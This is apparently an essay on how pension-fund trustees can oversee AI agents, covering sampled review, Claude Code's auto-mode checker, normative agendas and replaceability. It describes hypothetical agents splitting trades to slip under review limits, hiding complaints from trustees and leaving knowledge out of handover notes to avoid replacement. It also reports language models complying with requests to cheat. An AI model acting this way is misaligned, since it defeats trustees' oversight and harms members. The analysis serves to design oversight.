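Software projects have already reached this scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising copies of Claude, converted a 535,496-line program from one programming language to another in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies were together writing about 1,300 lines a minute.

People read code much more slowly than that. At one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), reviewers covered a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the common advice to go no faster. At that rate, one minute of Claude's peak output takes six and a half hours to read, and 535,496 lines take about 2,700 hours. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports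 a faster rate of about 630 lines an hour, counting blank lines and comments, but even that would mean 850 hours of reading, more than three times the 264 hours in 11 days.

Reading still faster doesn't solve the problem. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites measurements from 1991 of how many errors code reviewers found at different speeds. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third:

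| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reading five times as fast barely changed the number of errors found per hour. If trustees are like these reviewers, skimming every file will catch about as many errors as reading a fifth of the files carefully. Skimming also leaves a record that someone reviewed every file.

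Sumner did not try to read every line. Two other copies of Claude checked each line without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the old and new code by hand. The new program also had to pass the old one's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The conversion introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the result is still impressive. It depended heavily on a test suite that defined correct behaviour before the agents started, and the fund has nothing comparable for deciding which companies to own.

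### What people catch when an agent asks permission

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each risky action and can block it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users reviewed them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse larger proposals, although a plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

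To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The AI checker judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

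| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker stopped 89%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the checker missed, so they were least useful where the fund would most want a second opinion. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone.

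The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate did not change.

The task was artificial and the testers had no stake in the code, so 13.6% is probably too low for people protecting their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the real checker blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

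Real projects provide weaker evidence that attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more, but Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern better.

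*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. However, a recorded review may not involve a person. In the data behind *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, other agents alone reviewed 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 16%.

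### The chance of catching something

If the trustees can't review everything well, they can review a random sample. Suppose they check a share s of the agents' decisions, and notice a bad one with probability d when they see it. The chance that they catch any particular bad act is sd. The chance that m bad acts all get past them is (1 − sd)ᵐ, so they catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − sd)ᵐ.

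| Review | One bad act | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of decisions, 13.6% detection | 0.7% | 7% | 49% |
| 5% of decisions, 89% detection | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 5% of decisions, perfect detection | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| All decisions, 5% detection | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| All decisions, 13.6% detection | 14% | 77% | Nearly 100% |

The third and fourth rows are identical. A tired reviewer who looks at every file and notices one bad act in twenty approves twenty times as many files as an infallible reviewer who looks at a twentieth of them, but the two protect the fund equally well.

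Sampling works well for finding repeated misconduct but not for stopping a single disaster. If an agent makes only one ruinous trade, a reviewer who checks a random 5% of trades and judges each one correctly will still miss it 95% of the time.

The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise 13.6% of the *kinds* of bad act and never recognise the rest. If an agent repeats one kind a hundred times, checking a 5% sample then has only a 13.5% chance of exposing the behaviour, not 49%. Reading more files of the same kind would barely help, because a trustee who does not understand swaps is as likely to miss the hundredth bad swap as the first.

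The trustees' chance of detecting a pattern of bad decisions depends more on how many files they read than on what share they read. Suppose they can study 100 files a week, at half an hour each, and recognize every bad decision among them. If 1% of decisions are bad, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one when the agents make 1,000 decisions a week, and 63% when the agents make 50,000. But the chance of catching any particular bad decision falls from 10% to 0.2%. As the agents' workload grows, the trustees can still learn how often the agents go wrong, but they stop almost none of the errors.

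### When the sample contains no errors

A sample with no errors in it does not prove that the agents made none. If a share p of all decisions is bad, a sample of n contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

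p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if the trustees study 100 files and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of the agents' decisions could still be bad, which is 1,500 of 50,000. After a year of clean weekly samples, the limit falls to about 29 bad decisions a week, provided the agents have not changed during that year. The rule also assumes that the trustees recognise every bad decision they see. If they recognise only 13.6%, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate as high as 22%.

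*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same mathematics to people's understanding of AI-written work. Auditors would choose pieces of research at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. A failed audit would stop any release that depended on the work. If staff can explain only three quarters of the work they approve, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they can explain 95% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits.

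### Reviewing by stakes

The trustees can avoid the problem of the single disaster by always reviewing the largest decisions. With 50,000 decisions a week, they could spend thirty hours on the 60 largest and twenty hours on 40 chosen at random from the rest. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend a similar division, in which low-risk actions go ahead with a record, medium-risk ones get an automatic check, and payments, deletions and other serious actions need a person's fresh approval. They warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them mechanically, so removing trivial requests also helps people stay attentive to the important ones.

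Agents can defeat this arrangement by dividing a large decision into small ones. Suppose they split a €50 million purchase into 100 purchases of €500,000, each below the limit for guaranteed review. The random sample of 40 would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them. To prevent this, the fund should apply its limit to the total that the agents put into one company over a month. Surapani and colleagues found a similar gap in controls on data. No mechanism they reviewed limited what an agent could piece together from many individually permitted requests.

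The random 40 are still worth reading. Without them, the agents could act as if nobody would ever see their small decisions, and the trustees would never learn if they had drawn the line between large and small decisions in the wrong place.

### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures have the same shortage of time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to watch government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as costly and list methods such as reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, which is another reason why a lack of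 frequent hearings does not necessarily mean that Congress is neglecting oversight.

For some decisions, alarms such as complaints work far better than samples. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse early payment to ten pensioners, and each has a 30% chance of complaining to a trustee. The trustees have a 97% chance of hearing from at least one of them, but only a 40% chance of finding a case by checking 5% of decisions, even if they catch every error in that sample. Complaints also take up none of the trustees' time until something goes wrong.

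But nobody complains when the fund pays a false claim, and a manager who overcharges 100,000 members by two euros each may never annoy any of them enough to complain. Complaints reveal only harm that someone notices and minds, so the trustees should concentrate their own checks on the rest. The trustees also have to receive complaints directly, because agents that answer the fund's mail can settle or hide a complaint before a trustee sees it.

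This kind of oversight amounts to control only under some conditions. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modelled legislators who delegate to better-informed officials, and derived conditions under which delegation improves government and others under which it is equivalent to abdication.

### What deterrence requires

Sampling could also prevent bad acts that it never finds, if the agents expect it. Suppose a bad act is worth 1 to an agent when it escapes and costs the agent L when the trustees catch it. The act is not worth the risk if

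L > (1 − sd) / sd.

If a check always detects the act, checking a 5% sample deters it when the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. If a check detects the act only 13.6% of the time, the penalty must be more than 146 times the gain. The agent must also be unable to tell which decisions the trustees will check. The fund can ensure this by drawing the sample only after the agents have committed to their decisions, but it must draw the sample before any irreversible decisions take effect.

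It is less clear what could serve as a penalty for an AI agent. Suspension or retraining deters an agent only if it would frustrate the agent's aims and the agent takes that into account when it acts. A penalty also can't deter an honest mistake. The company that supplies the agents is easier to deter, because it can lose money. A contract could charge the company for each bad decision in the sample, scaled up to cover the decisions outside the sample. This would give the company a reason to find faults before the reviewers do.

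Audits may deter carelessness most effectively in the human reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues expect that the mere possibility of an audit would lead researchers to understand more of what they approve. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

### Decisions or policy

The longest trial of sampled review took place at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board sent a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

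The Board nevertheless reported that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as free of error, nearly three-quarters came back to the Board. Appealed decisions are probably worse than average, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But the Board counted errors very leniently, and Ho and colleagues conclude that the review was probably ineffective by design, because correcting more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure. People whose work is sampled can easily inflate its measured accuracy if they also decide what counts as an error.

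The comparison shows that these reviewers had little influence even over the decisions they read. It does not test deterrence, because if the possibility of review had made the judges more careful, it would have improved the reviewed and unreviewed drafts alike.

Competent reviewers would have real authority over the decisions they sample, but their authority over the rest depends on how they use the findings. Suppose the trustees study 100 of 50,000 decisions and find four wrongful refusals, all caused by the same badly written rule. Correcting only those four would leave about 2,000 similar refusals in place, but the trustees could correct nearly all of them by rewriting the rule and having the agents reconsider the week's refusals. Sumner worked this way, fixing the process that produced bad code instead of repairing the code by hand. The Board seems to have done less of this. In a later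 report, GAO, the US government's auditor, found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors.

Checking a sample therefore gives the trustees authority over policy. They did not decide the 49,900 cases they never saw, and it would be misleading to put their names on them. This authority can still be real, and it is probably enough for most small investments. It is not enough for a pensioner whose claim the agents wrongly refused. Learning that 96% of decisions were correct does not help her, and a random sample is unlikely to include hers. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* calls quality assurance the leading academic response to the limits of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. For decisions about individuals, the fund needs both a sample to improve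 the rule and a right of appeal to a human trustee.

### When an AI does the checking

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that having people review all AI-written code does not work because reviewers approve changes that look right, the queue grows as the agents get faster, and the company gets neither speed nor assurance. Monperrus would have other agents review the code and bring in people only for high-risk changes or when an agent is unsure. Anthropic's tester study supports the criticism of routine human approval. But Monperrus acknowledges that the writing and reviewing agents may make the same errors if they come from the same model family.

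Who is in charge depends on who sets the checker's rules, even if the checker improves the detection rate. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the fixed part of the checker's instructions, including how to judge whether the user authorised an action. Users can specify which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

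In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the checker allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

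If the fund used such a checker, the trustees would have to check it too, and a random sample would not be enough. Suppose 50 of 50,000 weekly decisions are bad and the checker blocks 89% of the bad ones, letting five or six through. Trustees who read 100 of the approved decisions each week would come across a bad one about once every 90 weeks. Planting known errors would measure what the checker misses much faster.

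The trustees would make better use of their reading time by reviewing the decisions the checker refuses. If the checker also blocks 0.4% of the harmless decisions, it will refuse about 244 a week, of which about 44 are bad. The trustees could study 100 of these and see both bad and harmless decisions, including those where the checker misinterpreted what they wanted. If the checker's verdicts on old decisions change when the trustees change a rule, the trustees still govern through the checker, much as they would through a human inspector. But if the supplier can rewrite the checker's fixed instructions without the board's consent, the supplier has final control over what the checker blocks.

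## Setting the ends while agents choose the means

Trustees who can't read 50,000 decisions a week can still decide what those decisions are for. They could tell the agents to provide secure pensions, avoid tobacco and treat young and old members fairly, and let the agents choose the investments. Five trustees can agree on a page of aims in an afternoon, and those aims then apply to every decision, including those nobody reads. This division of work seems to suit both sides, since the agents know more about markets and the trustees presumably know what they want.

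### Citizens who choose the aims

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) defends this division for voters, who have jobs and families and cannot also master economics. He argues that citizens are still "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues them. The aims must be fairly definite, and citizens must also settle the trade-offs between them, such as how much hospital quality to give up for lower taxes.

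One argument for this division is that nobody is publicly recognised as an expert on aims. Engineers can show that they know more than other people about bridges, but there is no accepted test for who is best at weighing liberty against security. Another argument is that delegating the means can give people more control. Citizens who voted directly on every law would share control more equally, but they would decide so badly that each would have less of it. Similarly, trustees who set the aims of 50,000 decisions may control more than trustees who make 100 decisions themselves.

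The experts must also pursue the aims they receive. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on for this. Solidarity means that experts share the citizens' background and outlook. Overlapping understanding means that people who know part of a subject can follow some of an expert's reasoning and notice dishonesty. Competition leads experts from rival parties to raise evidence that the others ignore. Under sanctions, incompetent or unfaithful experts lose their reputations or their posts.

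Most of these mechanisms are weaker for the fund's agents. The agents do not share the trustees' background, rival models often make the same mistakes, and it is unclear what would count as punishing an agent. Overlapping understanding is easier to arrange, because the fund can hire an analyst who understands part of what the agents do.

Christiano at first thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, even if the citizens had no idea whether they did. Prijić-Samaržija objected that this required blind trust. He now accepts that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence and a way to respond when those grounds fail. They don't need an expert's knowledge for this, because they can notice when other scientists reject the theory behind a policy. The trustees likewise need a source of information that is independent of the agents.

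### Soldiers and speculators

Many armies use a similar division, called mission command. A commander says what a unit has to achieve and why, and her subordinates choose how, because they can see the ground and she can't. Suppose she orders a company to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river. If the captain finds the river shallow enough to wade, he knows that holding the bridge is not enough.

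Mission command works best among officers who have trained together for years. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no such professional background, and that correcting it in conversation may not change its underlying tendencies. A model's training may cover a lot about pension funds in general, but it won't cover what these five trustees take for granted.

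The economist Robin Hanson proposes that people vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how high it would be with and without a proposed policy. The policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure. Speculators would have a reason to be careful because they would lose money if they were wrong. But a board that used this method would have to put everything it cared about into one score, and the speculators would have no reason to consider anything the score left out.

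### Three lawful ways to maximise returns

Suppose the trustees order the agents to "maximise returns within the law". The fund has 100,000 members and €500 million to invest, and the agents find three lawful uses for the money:

| Investment | Expected return per year | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | €30.0 million | Retired members, whose pensions the fund may have to cut after a crash |
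| Lend to private companies for ten years | €30.1 million | Sick members, because the fund would be short of cash and would suspend early payments |
| Buy 5,000 flats where pensioners live and raise rents to the legal limit | €30.2 million | The tenants, who would each pay €2,000 a year more |

The order requires the agents to buy the flats. The fund earns €200,000 a year more than it would from shares, which is €2 for each member, while the tenants pay an extra €10 million. The agents did exactly what the trustees asked, but the trustees might well have chosen differently if they had seen the table.

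The order did not specify how to weigh one group of pensioners against another, so the agents decided that through their ranking. Governments have the same problem. *Democracy from Public Administration* argues that officials have discretion over democratic values and the trade-offs among them, as well as over the means of carrying out policy. The political theorist William Galston writes that Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* rebuts the "naive view" that legislatures delegate only narrow technical questions.

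The trustees could forbid the agents from raising pensioners' rents, but each ban prevents only a harm that somebody has thought of. With that ban in place, the agents would choose the private loans and suspend early payments.

A stated trade-off covers more cases. If each euro that a pensioner loses cancels two euros of return, the flats are worth only €10.2 million a year. But someone still has to put a price on making a dying member wait for her money. If the agents supply that figure, they may still be deciding the matter.

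### Ends that change with the means

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the philosopher John Dewey retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burned down with pigs inside, the owners liked the taste of the meat, and people then burned down a house whenever they wanted pork. Dewey argued that this is absurd only because the value of an end depends partly on the means of reaching it. People judge whether an end is worth having partly by what it takes to get it.

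Suppose the trustees want to leave the coal industry, then learn that selling within a month would cost €40 million and selling over two years would cost €3 million. They may decide that two years is soon enough. Their aim was incomplete without a price limit, as a defender of the division could point out, but people often don't know what they would pay until they face the choice. Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* likewise treats ends as something people can reason about and revise, not as fixed inputs to a calculation of means.

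In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) accepts something close to this. He says the model in which citizens only choose aims is incomplete, because people also need some awareness of whether society is pursuing those aims. They can then rethink the aims when they see what the resulting society is like. Dewey's objection therefore succeeds against an order that the trustees never revisit, but not against one that they revise as they learn what carrying it out would sacrifice. To revise it in time, they have to learn of each sacrifice before the agents make it.

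The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to political "shortcuts" that ask citizens to defer blindly to others, including experts. In a passage from her *Democracy without Shortcuts*, quoted in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, she says people must be able to identify with the laws they live under and "endorse them as their own". According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, she objects that rule by experts skips the work of justifying policies to those who must comply with them. The trustees could easily defend "good returns" to a tenant without justifying her rent.

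Lafont's standard is less demanding than it may sound. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) quotes her as saying that citizens who keep "some capacity for control" over decision-makers are not deferring blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) also separates political from informational blind deference, so a trustee can know far less than the agents without being politically powerless. But the trustee must be able to discover the rent rise and reverse it. The tenants have a stronger complaint than the trustees because the tenants did not choose the aim and may have no way to change it.

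### Broad goals and dishonesty

A broad goal can also make it easier to ask for something shameful. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. They could therefore earn more by lying. In two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report for them. The results were nearly the same in both:

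| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine, trained on one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Machine, with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who cheated by setting rules had to tell the machine, for example, to report a six after a roll of two. With the dial, she could ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport any roll. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can deny, even to themselves, that they asked for it.

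Later experiments used written instructions and compared human agents with four language models. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions in the die game asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to, although they did so slightly more in a second game about declaring income for tax.

The agents themselves differed much more. Humans carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, worked better than general reminders to be fair.

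The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The trustees would write their instructions in words, so the dial's 15% may be too pessimistic for them, although "maximise returns" is very close to one end of the dial. Experiments in which people cheat for a few cents also can't show how often a pension board would cheat. But they identify two safeguards that trustees lose if they give a compliant agent only a goal: having to spell out the dishonest act, and having an employee who might refuse to do it. Because explicit bans worked, trustees have a reason to name some forbidden means, even if they leave the rest to the agents.

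### Writing a normative agenda

Baum and colleagues offer the most promising current repair. In their proposal, a principal writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a human. The principal later inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process.

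The main example is a professor who heads a research group and whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. But most of the refusals affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice and the agent gives priority to older commitments with journalists and collaborators. The professor cares a lot about her students but never wrote this down. She notices the problem only when she looks at the whole week, and can then add student supervision to the agenda.

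Baum and colleagues don't expect any agenda to be complete. A rule to decline unsolicited media requests may be sensible until a long-standing collaborator writes as a journalist. The principal revises her ends after seeing the means, which answers much of Dewey's objection. But the revision comes too late for the students, who have already missed a week of supervision. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations first, which would catch some of these problems. The agenda can also require the agent to ask before acting in some cases, but the agent must then recognise those cases.

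The process can fail in four ways, which would look something like this at the fund:

| Failure | What happens at the fund | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The trustees never mention the rents that pensioners pay | The trustees |
| Translation | The trustees write "avoid hardship", but the software reduces it to a fixed rent limit | The supplier |
| Compliance | The software represents the agenda correctly, but the agents raise the rents anyway | The supplier |
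| Inspection | Nobody compares the rent increases with the agenda | The trustees, or the supplier if the records are unusable |

The division is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Better drafting won't help if the agents ignore the draft, and more obedient agents will follow a bad draft more closely.

A board could write an impressive agenda, hold regular inspections and change nothing, so the paperwork could create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues admit that their method cannot prevent this, but say that three features make it possible to detect. A real agenda gives reasons, not just a checklist. A real inspection compares whole patterns of behaviour with those reasons. The principal also has to answer for harm within her role, even if she was not at fault.

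The last part of the reply is a weak test of control because, as Frankfurt argued, responsibility does not require control. The other two parts are more useful, but only if someone examines what the documents say. The fund can test this more directly by rerunning old rent cases without the protection for tenants, as it could rerun old pension claims, and checking whether any decisions change.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal, so it does not fully cover a board. Five trustees may all sign "avoid hardship" while disagreeing about whether a €2,000 rent increase counts as hardship. Baum and colleagues also think current agents probably don't meet their requirements, and argue that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

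### When choosing the ends is enough

The trustees can leave the means to the agents if they would accept any means their instructions allow, and if they can correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. An order to copy a share index as cheaply as possible nearly meets these conditions, because most ways of doing it affect pensioners in much the same way. But an agent might still save money by lending out the shares, and the fund would then lose its votes on them.

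The fund can check for such gaps. For each of 20 standing instructions, someone other than the agents writes three lawful plans that satisfy it but differ as much as possible in who gains and who loses. If the trustees strongly prefer one plan in eight of the 20 cases, those eight instructions leave open something the trustees care about. If the agents write the plans, they can easily fake the test by offering three versions of the same one. The test will also miss any harm that the author of the plans didn't think of.

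For those eight instructions, the trustees could add the missing trade-off or choose among the plans themselves. Choosing a plan takes much less time than approving every step. People also seem willing to reject plans, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of those it presented.

Revision works only for harms the fund can undo. If the trustees discover the rent increase after a year, they can lower the rents and repay the tenants. But by the time they discover that the agents suspended early payments, some sick members may already have died. The trustees should therefore decide for themselves whether to suspend early payments, however carefully they have written their aims.

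## Whether the agents can be replaced

If the agents keep ignoring the trustees' aims, the trustees can dismiss them. People often treat the power to dismiss as the real test of who is in charge, because it seems to be effective even when the principal can't judge the agents' work. Trustees who can't follow the agents' reasoning may still notice that a similar fund pays better pensions at lower cost, and switch to that fund's agents. The present agents' supplier then has a reason to make them serve the trustees in every decision, including those nobody reads.

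American administrative law relies on the same idea. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it let the President dismiss members only for specified faults, to keep them independent of him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a new law that let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, determine spending cuts that the President then had to carry out. The President appoints the Comptroller General, but only Congress can remove him. The Court reasoned that an officer will obey whoever can remove him, so Congress would in effect be executing the law.

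Congress had never removed a Comptroller General. Justice White, dissenting, thought the threat of removal was hardly real, because removal required a specified fault, a majority in both houses, and either the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The trustees' contract already gives them the power of removal, so White's question of how hard the power is to use is more useful to them than the majority's question of who holds it.

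In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") as responses to bad service. Complaints carry more weight when the customer could leave, but exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, leaving few people to press for improvement, and public money protected the railways from lost revenue. A large AI company might be just as indifferent to losing one pension fund as a customer.

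### The parts of replaceability

Replaceability is the principal's ability to dismiss an agent and carry on at a bearable cost. The fund can measure five parts of it:

| Part | Suppose that at the fund |
|---|---|
| Time to switch | New agents need six months before they can take over fully |
| Loss during the switch | Delays and mistakes cost €400,000 a month, and setting up the new agents costs €1 million |
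| Knowledge that leaves with the agents | Rebuilding it costs €600,000 |
| Independent alternatives | Three suppliers make offers, but two use the same model as the present agents |
| Control of the handover | The outgoing agents write the notes for their successors |

The contract may let the fund leave on 30 days' notice, but this measures only how soon the fund can stop paying the supplier. It is almost useless for judging how soon the fund could manage without the supplier. A list of suppliers can also mislead. The fund has three offers but only one alternative that is likely to make different mistakes.

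The handover matters because the outgoing agents may be the only ones who know why the fund treats certain cases as exceptions. An agent that wanted to keep its position could leave these reasons out of its notes. An honest agent might also omit them, since it may not realise that its successor doesn't know them.

### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A threat to dismiss the agents is credible only if carrying it out would leave the fund better off. If S is the cost of switching, h is the yearly harm the present agents do, h′ is the yearly harm their replacements would do, and T is the number of years the replacements would serve, the condition is

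S < (h − h′)T.

With the figures above, S is €4 million, made up of €2.4 million for six months of disruption, plus €1 million and €600,000. If the replacements would serve for five years, the trustees should switch only if the present agents do at least €800,000 a year more harm than the replacements would. Agents that stay below that limit are safe from replacement, even if everyone on the board knows about the harm.

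| Situation | Cost of switching | Extra yearly harm before dismissal pays |
|---|---|---|
| As above | €4 million | €800,000 |
| A poor handover doubles the time to twelve months | €6.4 million | €1.28 million |
| A second system stands ready and could take over in a month | €0.6 million | €120,000 |
| The replacements have the same fault | Any | Dismissal never pays |

The third row assumes that the fund has already set up the second system and keeps its own records, so it would have to rebuild only €200,000 worth of knowledge. If these preparations cost €150,000 a year, the stronger threat of replacement must prevent more than that much harm a year to justify them. The fourth row is the most troubling, because cheap switching is worthless if h and h′ are equal.

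The trustees also have to notice the harm. A shortfall of €800,000 a year is 0.16% of a €500 million fund. Suppose luck alone typically moves the fund's yearly return two percentage points above or below those of similar funds. The trustees would need more than 600 years of results to tell a shortfall of 0.16% from bad luck, but only about four to detect a shortfall of 2%. Dismissal can therefore discipline an agent whose work the principal can't judge only when the failures are large or the results come quickly.

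### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026, a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic tested whether the military could replace Claude. Anthropic wanted limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems. A senior official admitted that removing it would be very painful, but said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing its hand.

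A principal that deals with many suppliers may accept a loss on one dismissal to make its threats to the others more believable, or because its officials are angry. The simple condition does not account for these motives. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. The threat was credible, but Anthropic still refused to give way because it preferred losing the business to dropping the limits.

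Estimates of how long it would take the Pentagon to replace Claude varied widely. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Other insiders thought it would take at least three months to get an equally powerful tool onto the classified networks (Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026)). Users gave the longest estimate, warning that the replacement could take 18 months (Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026)).

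All of these were forecasts, and some came from people who wanted to keep Claude. Air Force Times (2026) found some military users delaying the switch and others preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. A board can meet the same resistance if it votes to dismiss agents that its staff prefer.

The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Whoever was right, a sole supplier has more bargaining power than one of several. A Pentagon official quoted by MeriTalk said, "We need to have more than one option", and the department had invited four AI companies to provide models.

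### Surgeons and officials

A patient in the middle of an operation can't safely replace her surgeon, but that does not put the surgeon in charge of her life. She agreed to the operation beforehand, could have gone to someone else, and may never need this surgeon again. She depends on the surgeon for one task that lasts a few hours. The fund's agents handle most of its business every week, so the harm that losing them would do can influence almost anything the board wants to do.

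Officials present the opposite problem. A government can replace any one of them but may still be unable to manage without officials as a group. Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), compared the individual official to a cog in a machine that he can neither start nor stop. Political leaders hold office temporarily and are amateurs compared with their trained officials, so a minister could dismiss a different official every week without gaining any control over her department.

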